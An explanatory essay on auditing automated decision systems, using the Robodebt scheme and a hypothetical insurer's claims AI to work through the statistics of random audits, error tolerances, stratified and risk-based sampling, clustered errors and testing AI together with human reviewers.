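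Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The government's own lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. According to the Royal Commission's overview, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the proposal put to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that how the department assessed income would not change. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

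The scheme ended in November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining claims, and paid another A$112 million in a settlement. Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

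The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Refunds could restore the money but not much else. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. Services Australia expects compensation payments for people who want an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. A debt decision isn't easily reversible for someone who can't pay the rent while they contest it, even if it may look that way.

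The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017, when the damage was already apparent. Its recommendations include a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of the rules that automated systems apply, and a body with power to monitor and audit those systems.

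A human signature would not necessarily have prevented all this. Staff applied the new approach by hand from July 2015, before the online system was ready. They investigated 100,000 discrepancies in that phase, compared with the usual 20,000 a year, presumably because they no longer had to get records from employers. The old process had protected people because officers had to collect evidence, and that work also kept the volume down. At 20,000 cases a year, the department would have investigated fewer than 90,000 discrepancies over the life of the scheme, so even an unlawful method would have harmed far fewer people.

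The old limit also had a drawback, because it left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, and some of the people involved had been overpaid. But the Commission thought the 20,000 riskiest files had probably already yielded most of the money. Averaging would also have been unlawful at any volume. Officials kept using it despite legal warnings, and having more reviewers could not have fixed that.

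Robodebt also shows how an audit can miss errors. Glenn examined the system's rules and was satisfied in 2017 that its debts were accurate, based on the information the department had when it made each decision. That information was often an annual income total. An auditor who repeats a system's calculation from the same data will find almost none of its errors, and finding Robodebt's meant checking people's payslips.

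### The hours that appeals take

Relatively few people complained to the Ombudsman about their Robodebts. An answer to the Parliament of Australia gives 331 complaints in the five months to March 2017, or about one for every 380 people who had received a debt notice in 2016. The periods don't match exactly and people could also complain elsewhere, but the complaint rate greatly understated how often the debts were wrong.

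Recipients had good reasons for not responding. The notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt. Some went to old addresses, and some recipients no longer had payslips or couldn't reach a former employer. The department had also left its compliance team's telephone number out of the notices so that people would respond online.

Even successful appeals did little for anyone else. Tribunal members set aside a number of Robodebts because income averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept using it for everyone else. After a successful appeal, a well-run insurer would look for other claims that the AI had decided in the same way.

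Appeals also use review capacity in proportion to volume. The earlier estimate of 590 appeals a month assumed that the insurer's customers appeal as rarely as those in KFF's data. Suppose that it explains its denials clearly and puts a telephone number on the letter, and that claimants then appeal 0.4% of all claims, at 15 minutes each. Suppose also that 0.5% of claims need prior review, at 12 minutes each. At a million claims a month, the 2,400 hours divide as follows:

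| Work | Claims a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 5,000 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 4,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Left for audits | | | 400 |

If volume grows by 10%, prior review and appeals take another 200 hours, which uses up half of the audit time. A higher error rate would probably also bring more appeals, so the audit could lose hours just when the insurer most needed it. The insurer can recover those hours by making appeals harder, for instance by removing the telephone number, but this would improve its figures while leaving claimants worse off. Robodebt's designers hoped to save staff time in a similar way, but so many people needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer them.

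The insurer can look for wrong denials that appeals miss by sampling the denials nobody appealed. If it denies 190,000 claims, claimants appeal 4,000, and a third of those appeals succeed, as in KFF's data, the insurer corrects about 1,330 wrong denials. If only 1% of the 186,000 unappealed denials are wrong, another 1,860 people have lost money they were owed. The insurer has 400 hours to look for these errors.

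## How large a random audit must be

With the 400 hours a month it has left for audits, the insurer can check 4,000 claims at six minutes each. If 1% of its AI's decisions are wrong and auditors notice three quarters of the errors, they will find about 30, most of them small. The insurer worries more about serious errors, which it defines as wrong decisions that cost a claimant more than $1,000. If these are as rare as it hopes, its auditors may well check all 4,000 claims without finding one. That result wouldn't rule out serious errors, but it would put an upper limit on how common they are likely to be.

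### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the AI's decisions contain a serious error. A decision picked at random has a 1 − p chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance that n random decisions are all free of them is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a sample of 100 decisions will be clean 37% of the time, so a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. A sample of 300 will be clean only 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is much better evidence.

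To turn this into a limit, auditors can look for the error rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound, derived in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten cases, the rule gives 30% but the exact bound is 26%, so *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule only for more than 30 cases. That paper reminds surgeons who report no complications that their next patient could still have one. For the insurer's 4,000 claims, the bound is 0.075%.

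Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known among doctors in 1983 with an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples compares two contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, but its true rate could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse.

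Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three leaves out what people already know. A doctor might reasonably expect the new agent to resemble the old one. In their example, the doctor starts with an expected risk of 0.15% and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor can be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

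The objection is fair but less helpful to someone who has to limit an insurer's volume. What people know about a claims AI before the audit comes largely from the insurer, which usually wants a high limit. A neutral starting point doesn't settle the matter either, because statisticians commonly use at least two, which give bounds of 0.075% and 0.048% after 4,000 clean claims. A regulator can apply the rule of three without trusting anybody's expectations.

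### When the auditors find an error

If the auditors find one serious error, the insurer has to ask at what error rate a sample with one error or none would be only 5% likely. That means solving

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

and the answer is about 4.7/n. For two errors the bound is about 6.3/n, and for three about 7.8/n. The first error raises the bound by more than half.

Financial auditors have used such figures for decades. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces them from the sampling guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Auditors call a case in which staff didn't follow a required procedure a deviation. For a sample of 100, the table gives upper limits of 3.0% for no deviations, 4.7% for one and 6.2% for two.

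The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, gives an example of a similar test in *AS 2315*. An auditor will tolerate deviations in up to 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 has none, the auditor may accept that the true rate is probably below 5%. If it has two or more, the risk that the rate is above 5% is too great. The rule of three gives the same sample size, since 3/60 is 5%. The example doesn't cover the case of exactly one deviation, but the AICPA's table gives an upper limit of 7.7% for one in 60, so the sample would fail.

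### Why the total number of claims hardly matters

The chance that a randomly drawn claim is wrong equals the share of all claims that are wrong, no matter how many claims there are. The total matters only when the sample includes a large share of the claims, because few unchecked claims are then left that could contain an error.

The table gives the largest number of serious errors that is still plausible, at the 95% level, after a clean audit of 4,000 claims by auditors who never miss one:

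| Claims decided in the month | Largest plausible number of serious errors | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 73 | 0.073% |
| 1,000,000 | 747 | 0.075% |
| 10,000,000 | about 7,485 | 0.075% |

The share barely changes once there are 100,000 claims or more. AS 2315 likewise says that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

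Auditing a fixed percentage of decisions therefore gives odd results if the aim is to limit the error rate. At 1%, an insurer with 10,000 claims would check 100 and could show only that its error rate is below 3%. An insurer with ten million claims would check 100,000 and could show a rate below 0.003%, which is probably far more precision than it needs.

### Correcting for the errors that auditors miss

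A clean audit could also mean the auditors didn't look very hard. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports no side effects.

If auditors notice a share s of serious errors, each claim they check reveals one with probability p × s. Putting p × s in place of p in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

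With 4,000 claims and a detection rate of 0.75, the insurer's audit provides as much information as 3,000 perfect checks, so the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The same correction applies when auditors find errors. If they find 30 in 4,000 claims, the best estimate of the overall error rate is 30/3,000, or 1%, and the upper bound is about 1.4%.

The PCAOB recognises that an auditor may miss the fault in a document they examine, but says good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for people checking AI decisions, given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. An insurer that assumed s = 1 without measuring it would understate its bound by a quarter.

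The insurer's test with seeded errors was consistent with a detection rate as low as 66%, which would raise the bound to 0.114%. A careful insurer would use the 66% figure or seed more errors, especially serious ones.

### Limiting the share of errors or the number

The insurer can state its limit on errors in two ways. A rate tolerance is the largest share of decisions that may be wrong, such as 0.1%. A count tolerance, H, is the largest number of wrong decisions it accepts in a month, however many decisions are made, such as 300 serious errors.

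Under a rate tolerance of 0.1%, a clean audit of 4,000 claims is enough for either one million or ten million claims. The insurer could multiply its volume by ten without adding an auditor. So under a rate tolerance, the size of the audit doesn't cap volume, though prior review and appeals still would.

Under a count tolerance, the insurer has to multiply the bound by its volume, N, and the result must not exceed H:

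N × 3 / (n × s) ≤ H

which rearranges to

N ≤ n × s × H / 3

With 4,000 audits, a detection rate of 0.75 and H = 300, the insurer can decide at most 300,000 claims a month. At a million claims, 1,000 serious errors would still be plausible even if the audit found none.

To keep deciding a million claims, the insurer would need a clean audit of about 13,300 of them, which would take 1,330 hours. For ten million claims, it would have to audit about 133,000. The audit has to cover one claim in 75 at any volume, so a fixed percentage does make sense here. That percentage is 3/(s × H), which depends on how many errors the insurer will tolerate and how many its auditors notice.

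If the auditors find serious errors, the limit falls quickly:

| Serious errors found in 4,000 audits | Best estimate of the rate | Upper bound | Most claims a month with H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 190,000 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 143,000 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 116,000 |

These limits describe what the audit can support. An AI that decides a million claims may in fact make only 50 serious errors, but the insurer couldn't show this with 4,000 audits. (A working cap also has to leave room for prior review and appeals, which this calculation ignores.)

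Financial auditors use both kinds of tolerance. Under AS 2315, they set a tolerable rate when they test whether staff follow a procedure, and a tolerable misstatement, in total dollars, when they test an account balance. In one of the standard's examples, the auditor tolerates $50,000 of misstatement in a balance of $1 million, or 5%. If the balance grew to $10 million and the tolerance stayed at $50,000, or 0.5%, a clean sample would have to be roughly ten times as large.

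### Which tolerance to choose

The choice matters a great deal, since one tolerance lets volume grow without limit and the other stops it at 300,000 claims.

A rate tolerance fits when each decision has its own benefit and risk. A claimant cares about the chance that the insurer will get their claim wrong, which doesn't rise just because the insurer serves a million other people. A count tolerance would also treat growth as harmful even when the insurer only takes over claims from rivals with the same error rate.

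A count tolerance would also be easy to evade. An insurer limited to 300 serious errors could split into ten companies, each with its own limit of 300. Together they could make 3,000 errors, and claimants would be no safer. To limit the total, a regulator would have to set one limit for the whole market and divide it among insurers.

A count tolerance fits when dealing with errors requires a resource that doesn't grow with the number of decisions. Suppose the insurer sets aside $3 million a month to compensate people for serious errors, at an average of $10,000 each. It can afford 300 serious errors a month. If its premium income grows with the number of claims and it adds to the fund in proportion, the tolerance also grows, which makes it a rate tolerance. But if only a few specialists in the region can treat patients whose condition got worse after a wrong refusal, doubling premium income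 won't double the number of specialists.

The same goes for errors that harm people who get nothing from the system. If an AI agent changes a hospital network's software and one change in a million exposes patients' records, each additional change adds to the patients' risk, and they may gain nothing from most of the changes. When a single error would be a disaster, it is hard to set a tolerable error rate without considering how many decisions it will apply to.

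The case for a count tolerance is also stronger when the operator creates the volume itself, as with unsolicited offers.

An insurer can also set both a rate tolerance and a count tolerance. With a rate tolerance of 0.1% and a count tolerance of 300 errors a month, the rate is the stricter limit below 300,000 claims a month and the count is stricter above that. For ordinary insurance claims, I think a rate tolerance alone is enough unless the capacity to correct errors is fixed.

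### Failing a good system

A test that allows no errors protects claimants from a bad AI, but it also fails many good ones. Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 0.02%, a fifth of the tolerated 0.1%. The auditors will find an average of 0.6 serious errors in 4,000 claims, so the audit will be clean in only 55% of months. In the other months, the insurer would have to explain a failed audit of an AI well within the limit.

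Factories have long faced this problem. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, the military first used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. It could not test every bullet because testing used them up, but skipping the tests altogether could have been disastrous in battle.

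Inspectors plan for two mistakes. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the usual values. If the insurer treats a serious error rate of 0.02% as good and 0.1% as bad, it would have to check about 8,900 claims and allow up to three serious errors to meet these values. That would take 890 hours, more than twice the review time it has.

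So the insurer must either find more review hours or accept frequent false alarms. False alarms may be tolerable if a failed audit first leads to a closer look, but they are disruptive if a failed audit stops the system at once.

### What a passed audit leaves open

The 95% describes how the method performs over many audits. If the serious error rate were exactly at the bound, one audit in 20 would find no serious errors. The 95% is not the probability that this month's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on how likely a high rate was before the audit.

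The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* describes a newborn, the daughter of one of its authors, who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Treating that bound as the actual rate gave the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the paper's best estimate gave 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test therefore understated the baby's risk.

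The insurer could make the same mistake when it chooses between two models. If it has a clean audit of the old model and uses the bound of 0.1% as that model's error rate, a new model with a measured rate of 0.05% looks twice as good, even though the old model's true rate may be 0.02%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators' use of the rule may similarly make a side effect nobody observed in trials look more frequent than it is.

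An audit can only find errors in the list it samples from. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books. This can't reveal debts that the company never recorded. Similarly, an insurer that samples decided claims won't find claims its system lost. As with Robodebt, the audit can also miss errors in the data behind a decision.

The result applies to the average claim in the month and model version that the auditors sampled. The error rate may be much higher in a small group of claims, and the result is weak evidence of how the next version of the model will perform.

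An insurer needs a larger sample to audit a claims AI than to audit an ordinary computer program. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter of the AICPA's 2017 guide, says that a single test of each type of automated control may be enough if the company has good controls over changes to its software, because computers process transactions consistently. This works for a rule that rejects every invoice without a number. But a claims AI reads doctors' letters and photographs of damaged roofs, and it can judge one correctly and misjudge the next, even though nobody has changed the software. One correct decision is therefore very little evidence that the others are correct.

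### How audits go wrong in practice

An audit that checks only the easiest claims to review can miss every serious error. Suppose that 5% of claims include handwritten documents, and that the AI makes serious errors on 1% of these and on none of the rest. A million claims would then contain 500 serious errors. If auditors skip handwritten files because they are slow to read, they will find none of these errors, even if they check 100,000 claims. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* states that whether a sample is representative depends on how the auditor selected it, not on its size.

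AS 2315 requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, and ideally that the sample come from the whole period. It allows "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items without any deliberate pattern. That may have been sensible when records were in filing cabinets, but an insurer whose claims are in a database can draw a random sample by computer at almost no cost.

Sometimes the auditors draw a claim and can't find the file. Replacing it with another claim could hide errors, because files may be missing for the same reason that the decision was wrong. The PCAOB says that auditors testing procedures should ordinarily count an item as a deviation if they can't examine it in any suitable way. The insurer could likewise count a missing file as an error until somebody finds it.

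Repeating an audit until it passes also makes the result less reliable. An AI with a serious error rate of exactly 0.1% passes a clean-sample test 5% of the time. If a manager may discard a failed audit and draw a new sample, the chance of getting a pass rises to 14% with up to three attempts in all, and to 46% with up to twelve.

Keeping the error in the count and checking more claims is more honest. If the auditors find one serious error in 4,000 claims and none in another 2,330, the formula for one error brings the bound back to 0.1%. But the insurer has now had two chances to pass, and an AI with an error rate at the limit would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Auditors do use plans with several stages, but they fix the sample sizes and pass marks before they start, to keep the total risk at the level they chose.

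Auditors who see the AI's answer first may simply agree with it. If this cuts their detection rate from 75% to 40%, the true bound almost doubles, to 0.19%, even though the audit finds fewer errors. The obvious remedy is a blind audit, in which the auditor decides the claim without seeing the AI's decision and then compares the two.

Blind audits are slower, though. If deciding a claim from the beginning takes 20 minutes, the insurer can audit only 1,200 claims in 400 hours. Even if blind auditors caught 95% of serious errors, the bound would be 0.26%, which is worse than the 0.1% from ordinary checks. The bound depends on the number of effective checks, n × s, and on these figures an hour of ordinary checking gives 7.5 of them, while an hour of blind auditing gives fewer than three.

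That comparison is a little unfair to blind audits, because the errors that ordinary auditors miss are likely to be the ones that the AI explains most persuasively, and seeded errors may not include any of that kind. The insurer could reasonably use a tenth of its audit hours for blind checks. These 120 or so claims a month would be too few to put a tight upper limit on the rate of serious errors, but they could reveal common types of smaller error that its other auditors never notice.

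### Testing the AI and its reviewers together

The insurer's audit tests decisions that the AI made alone. Many systems pass their doubtful cases to people, so the combined accuracy of the AI and the reviewers is what matters to the person affected. In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues describe a way to test this. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI.

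They tried it with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. An answer above a certain confidence would stand, and any other would go to a clinician. The test had four steps:

1. On 375 of the cases, find the confidence threshold that sends the fewest answers to clinicians while the combination still gets at least 81% right.
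2. Freeze the threshold.
3. Apply it to the other 375 cases and calculate a 95% lower bound on the share that the combination gets right.
4. Qualify the system only if that bound is at least 76%.

The first step aims five points above the target because a threshold that suits one set of cases usually does a little worse on another. Across the targets Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95% of thresholds qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. Nobody may adjust a threshold after seeing the second set of results. A system that fails needs a new threshold and fresh cases.

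The model GLM-5.2 failed because of the lower bound. With clinicians reviewing 10.9% of its answers, the model and clinicians together got an estimated 76.2% right, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. The other 15 systems qualified, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. Its stated confidence took just five different values, which left no useful threshold.

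The test has a large gap, because no clinician actually reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right. For Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers stood in 70.4% of cases and were right about 84% of the time, the calculation is

0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

The clinicians' accuracy in this calculation is an assumption. According to the paper, they would have to be right in 68% of the cases they review for Sonnet 5 to qualify, but in 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If they were right in only 75%, just five of the 15 systems would still qualify. Their accuracy on ordinary cases could be a poor guide to their accuracy here, because they review the cases that were hard for the AI.

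An insurer can fill this gap by having its own reviewers handle the cases under their normal workload. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower end of the plausible range for reviewers' measured accuracy, and a cautious insurer would do the same for its detection rate. Even if the AI and its reviewers made no serious errors in 375 cases, that would only show a serious error rate below 0.8%. To show a rate below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 fresh cases with known correct answers and no serious errors.

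## Auditing errors that are rare, clustered or changing

A simple random sample gives a $150 windscreen repair the same chance of an audit as a $30,000 operation. The 3/n bound also holds only if auditors draw claims independently from a system that stays the same. If claims differ greatly in risk, one fault causes many errors, or the AI changes every week, the insurer can waste much of its 400 hours or overestimate what its audit proves.

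### Giving risky claims more of the audit

A stratum is a group of similar decisions that auditors sample separately. Suppose an improved version of the insurer's AI gets 4% of its 50,000 high-value claims wrong, counting errors of any size, and 0.25% of the other 950,000. If auditors divide 4,000 checks in proportion to the number of claims, the high-value stratum gets only 200, and they can expect to find eight of its 2,000 errors. (To keep the arithmetic simple, these auditors notice every error.)

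In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample so that it estimates the overall rate as precisely as possible. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which applies the rule to testing AI on a budget, gives each stratum a share of the sample in proportion to

N_h × S_h

where N_h is the number of decisions in stratum h and S_h is the standard deviation of the results within it. For decisions that are either right or wrong, S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate. Auditors learn little from another check in a stratum where nearly every decision is right, so the rule sends them where results vary more.

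| Stratum | N_h | Error rate | S_h | N_h × S_h | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value claims | 50,000 | 4% | 0.196 | 9,798 | 685 |
| Other claims | 950,000 | 0.25% | 0.050 | 47,441 | 3,315 |

With proportional sampling, the insurer would need about 5,240 audits to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as it does with Neyman's rule, so the rule saves it roughly 124 hours a month.

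The auditors can't simply pool their results afterwards. They would find about 27 errors in the first stratum and eight in the second, or 35 in 4,000, which suggests an error rate of 0.88%. That is twice the true rate, because they looked harder where errors were common. They have to weight each stratum's rate by its share of all claims:

0.05 × 27/685 + 0.95 × 8/3,315 ≈ 0.43%

The insurer may care more about harm than about the number of errors. If an error in a high-value claim does 20 times as much harm, the insurer can multiply that stratum's S_h by 20, which gives the stratum about 3,220 of the 4,000 audits. This allocation gives the best estimate of total harm, but it leaves only 780 audits for the other 950,000 claims. Auditors would find two errors there in an average month, and none in about one month in seven. An insurer that also wants to notice when decisions on ordinary claims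 are getting worse should give those claims more audits than this formula would give them.

Neyman's rule needs error rates that nobody knows before the audit, so auditors usually start with a small pilot sample. If the pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the estimated spread there is zero and the rule assigns that stratum no audits. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes this problem in YouTube's sampling of videos that break its rules. Automatic scores can also mislead auditors. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a system whose highest-scoring outputs got too few human checks, although people judged only 77% of them positively. A minimum number of audits per stratum protects against both mistakes.

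The gain from Neyman's rule over proportional sampling can also be tiny. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped answers to multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 with proportional sampling and 2.41 with Neyman's rule. Equal shares did badly because some groups were very small. The models they studied were often overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the researchers used stated confidence only to form the groups and measured accuracy against the correct answers.

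### Sampling by the money at stake

Financial auditors often give every dollar, rather than every transaction, the same chance of selection. This makes them 200 times as likely to select a $30,000 claim as a $150 one. The European Union has let the authorities that audit its spending choose between this method and giving each item an equal chance.

In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) draw transactions in proportion to their recorded value, then divide each result by its chance of selection to correct for drawing large transactions more often. If an insurer draws 4,000 claims this way and finds 20 that are wrong by half their value, it can estimate that 0.25% of the total value is wrong (20 × 0.5 / 4,000). In their simulations, sampling by value always gave tighter estimates than sampling transactions equally, and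 it helped most when a few transactions held most of the money.

Suppose customers claim $800 million a month. If auditors who notice 75% of errors find none in 4,000 claims drawn by value, at most about 0.1% of the money, or $800,000, is likely to be wrong. If they instead find no errors in a simple random sample of the same size, at most about 1,000 claims are likely to be wrong. If those were all claims for $30,000 operations, $30 million would be wrong.

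An insurer that samples claims by the amount it paid will never audit one it denied in full, because an item with a recorded value of zero has no chance of selection. It should sample by the amount claimed instead. Even then, money is an imperfect guide to harm. A refusal to pay for insulin may involve very few dollars but do serious harm, so the insurer would do better to put such claims in a separate stratum.

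### Sampling by a risk score

Liu's rule of thumb is that auditors need to find about 100 errors to estimate a rare error rate to within 20% of its true value. If 0.02% of the insurer's claims contain a serious error, auditors would have to check about 500,000 random claims to find that many.

A risk score estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong. Auditors can find more errors per hour by checking a larger share of the decisions with high scores. To avoid overstating the overall error rate, they weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a score marks 20,000 of a million claims as risky. The auditors check 2,000 of the risky claims, or one in ten, and 2,000 of the other 980,000, or one in 490. Each error they find then counts as 10 errors if the claim was marked risky and as 490 if it was not.

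If the AI makes 5,000 errors a month and the score puts 4,000 of them in the risky group, the standard error of the estimated total is about 720, compared with about 1,115 for a simple random sample of 4,000. But if the score is worthless and the errors are spread evenly, the standard error rises to about 1,550. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on a few errors that each count as 490, so finding one more or one fewer changes it substantially. If, in that case, the auditors had trusted the score and checked only 200 of the other claims, the standard error would be about 4,900, nearly as large as the total itself.

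Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same problem in real data. When they used a poorly trained model to choose which people's answers to reveal from a post-election survey, their estimates were less accurate than when they chose people at random. Their remedy is to mix the two methods, relying on the model's scores only as far as the data justify. With enough data, the mixture does at least as well as either method alone.

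Liu recommends a simpler mixture, which draws between 10% and 50% of the sample at random, regardless of score. If that share is 25%, no result can have more than four times the weight it would have in a simple random sample. Liu also favours a few broad strata over many narrow ones, partly because fewer items then change stratum when engineers retrain the scoring model.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used risk scores in this way every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the scores raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. When they made the score moderately worse in a simulation, the uncertainty intervals became 27% wider, and when they made it severely worse, 63% wider. The estimates still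 stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Giving the score much more influence over the sample than in their usual setting made the interval nearly three times as wide.

### When one fault causes many errors

Suppose the auditors pick 200 hospitals at random and check 20 claims from each, because one hospital's bills are quicker to check together. If the AI misreads a hospital's billing format, several of the 20 claims will be wrong for the same reason, and the later ones add little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

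1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of claims from each cluster (in this case a hospital), and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. If claims from the same hospital are no more alike than claims from different hospitals, r is 0. If the AI gets each hospital's claims either all right or all wrong, r is 1. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 4,000 audits provide about as much information as 1,380 independent ones. If the audits found no serious errors, we could then conclude that the serious error rate was below roughly 0.29%, compared with 0.1% if the checks were independent.

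If the insurer only wants to know the month's error rate, it can avoid this loss by drawing claims one at a time from the whole month's list. Predicting next month's rate is harder, because it depends on which new faults appear.

The correlation can be much higher when several AI agents attempt the same task. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found correlations between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of their seven datasets and none in the seventh. One of the six contained 520 attempts at 13 tasks. Its design effect was 17.6, so it provided about as much information as 30 independent attempts. They also tested a standard method for deciding how many cases an AI judge can safely handle alone. The method treats attempts as independent and is supposed to exceed the permitted error rate no more than 5% of the time. When they redrew the tasks at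 random in one heavily clustered dataset, the method exceeded that rate in 17.5% of trials.

The obvious corrections were so strict that they would have let the judge decide almost nothing. Gan and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, which keeps related attempts together. An insurer could resample whole hospitals in the same way.

A small fixed increase in sample size may not be enough to allow for clustered errors. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* adds 20% to a sample drawn in two stages, in case the transactions don't all have the same chance of selection. That is a slightly different problem from clustering, but 20% more audits would make up for a design effect of only 1.2. With 20 claims per hospital, a correlation of about 0.01 between errors at the same hospital would produce that effect.

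Because errors share causes, it helps to count faults as well as errors. Suppose auditors trace 30 errors in 4,000 claims to ten faults, six of which caused only one error each. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the sample size, which suggests that 6/4,000, or 0.15%, of claims contain an error from a fault nobody has found yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a cautious upper bound on the probability of such an error, which testers can update after every output. If most errors come from faults the insurer already knows, it can fix those. A long list of faults seen only once suggests that many more remain.

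### When the AI changes

Each version of the AI needs its own audit, so if the supplier updates it every week, the insurer's 4,000 monthly audits become 1,000 per version. With a detection rate of 0.75, 1,000 clean audits show only that a version's serious error rate is probably below 3/(1,000 × 0.75), or 0.4%. Four clean weekly samples together still limit the month's average to about 0.1%, but that average is little help in deciding whether to trust the current version. Doing 4,000 audits of each version would take 1,600 hours a month.

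The insurer can save much of this work by comparing versions. Suppose it runs the new version on last week's 250,000 claims and 2,500 of the decisions, or 1%, change. Any serious error that the update introduced on those claims must be among the changed decisions. If auditors check 300 of them at random and find no serious errors, at most about 1.3% of the changed decisions, or 0.013% of all claims, are likely to be seriously wrong. If the old version's serious error rate was below 0.1%, the new version's is probably below 0.113%, and the check took only 30 hours. Each bound has its own 5% risk of being wrong, so the combined risk could be as high as 10%. Auditors also learn little from the comparison about kinds of claim that didn't come up last week.

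Fixing a fault also creates a new version of the program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that engineers can either test the new version from the beginning or extrapolate from how quickly earlier fixes reduced failures. Extrapolation is quicker, but it assumes that the next fix will work like the previous ones and won't introduce new errors.

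*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on checking the combined errors of doctors and AI, notes that auditing again after every change will be hardest where suppliers update often. An insurer that buys its AI could ask in the contract for advance notice of updates and the right to stay on a version until it has audited the next one. Without these terms, its auditors may unknowingly combine results from two versions.

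The scores used for sampling change too. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that they give the same estimate within the margin of error. Even a model that never changes needs fresh audits, because the claims may change, as after a storm or when fraudsters learn what the AI accepts.

### Checking results as they arrive

Stopping an ordinary audit early because the results look good has the same flaw as repeating it until it passes. A sequential test is designed to account for early looks, so auditors can check the results after every claim.

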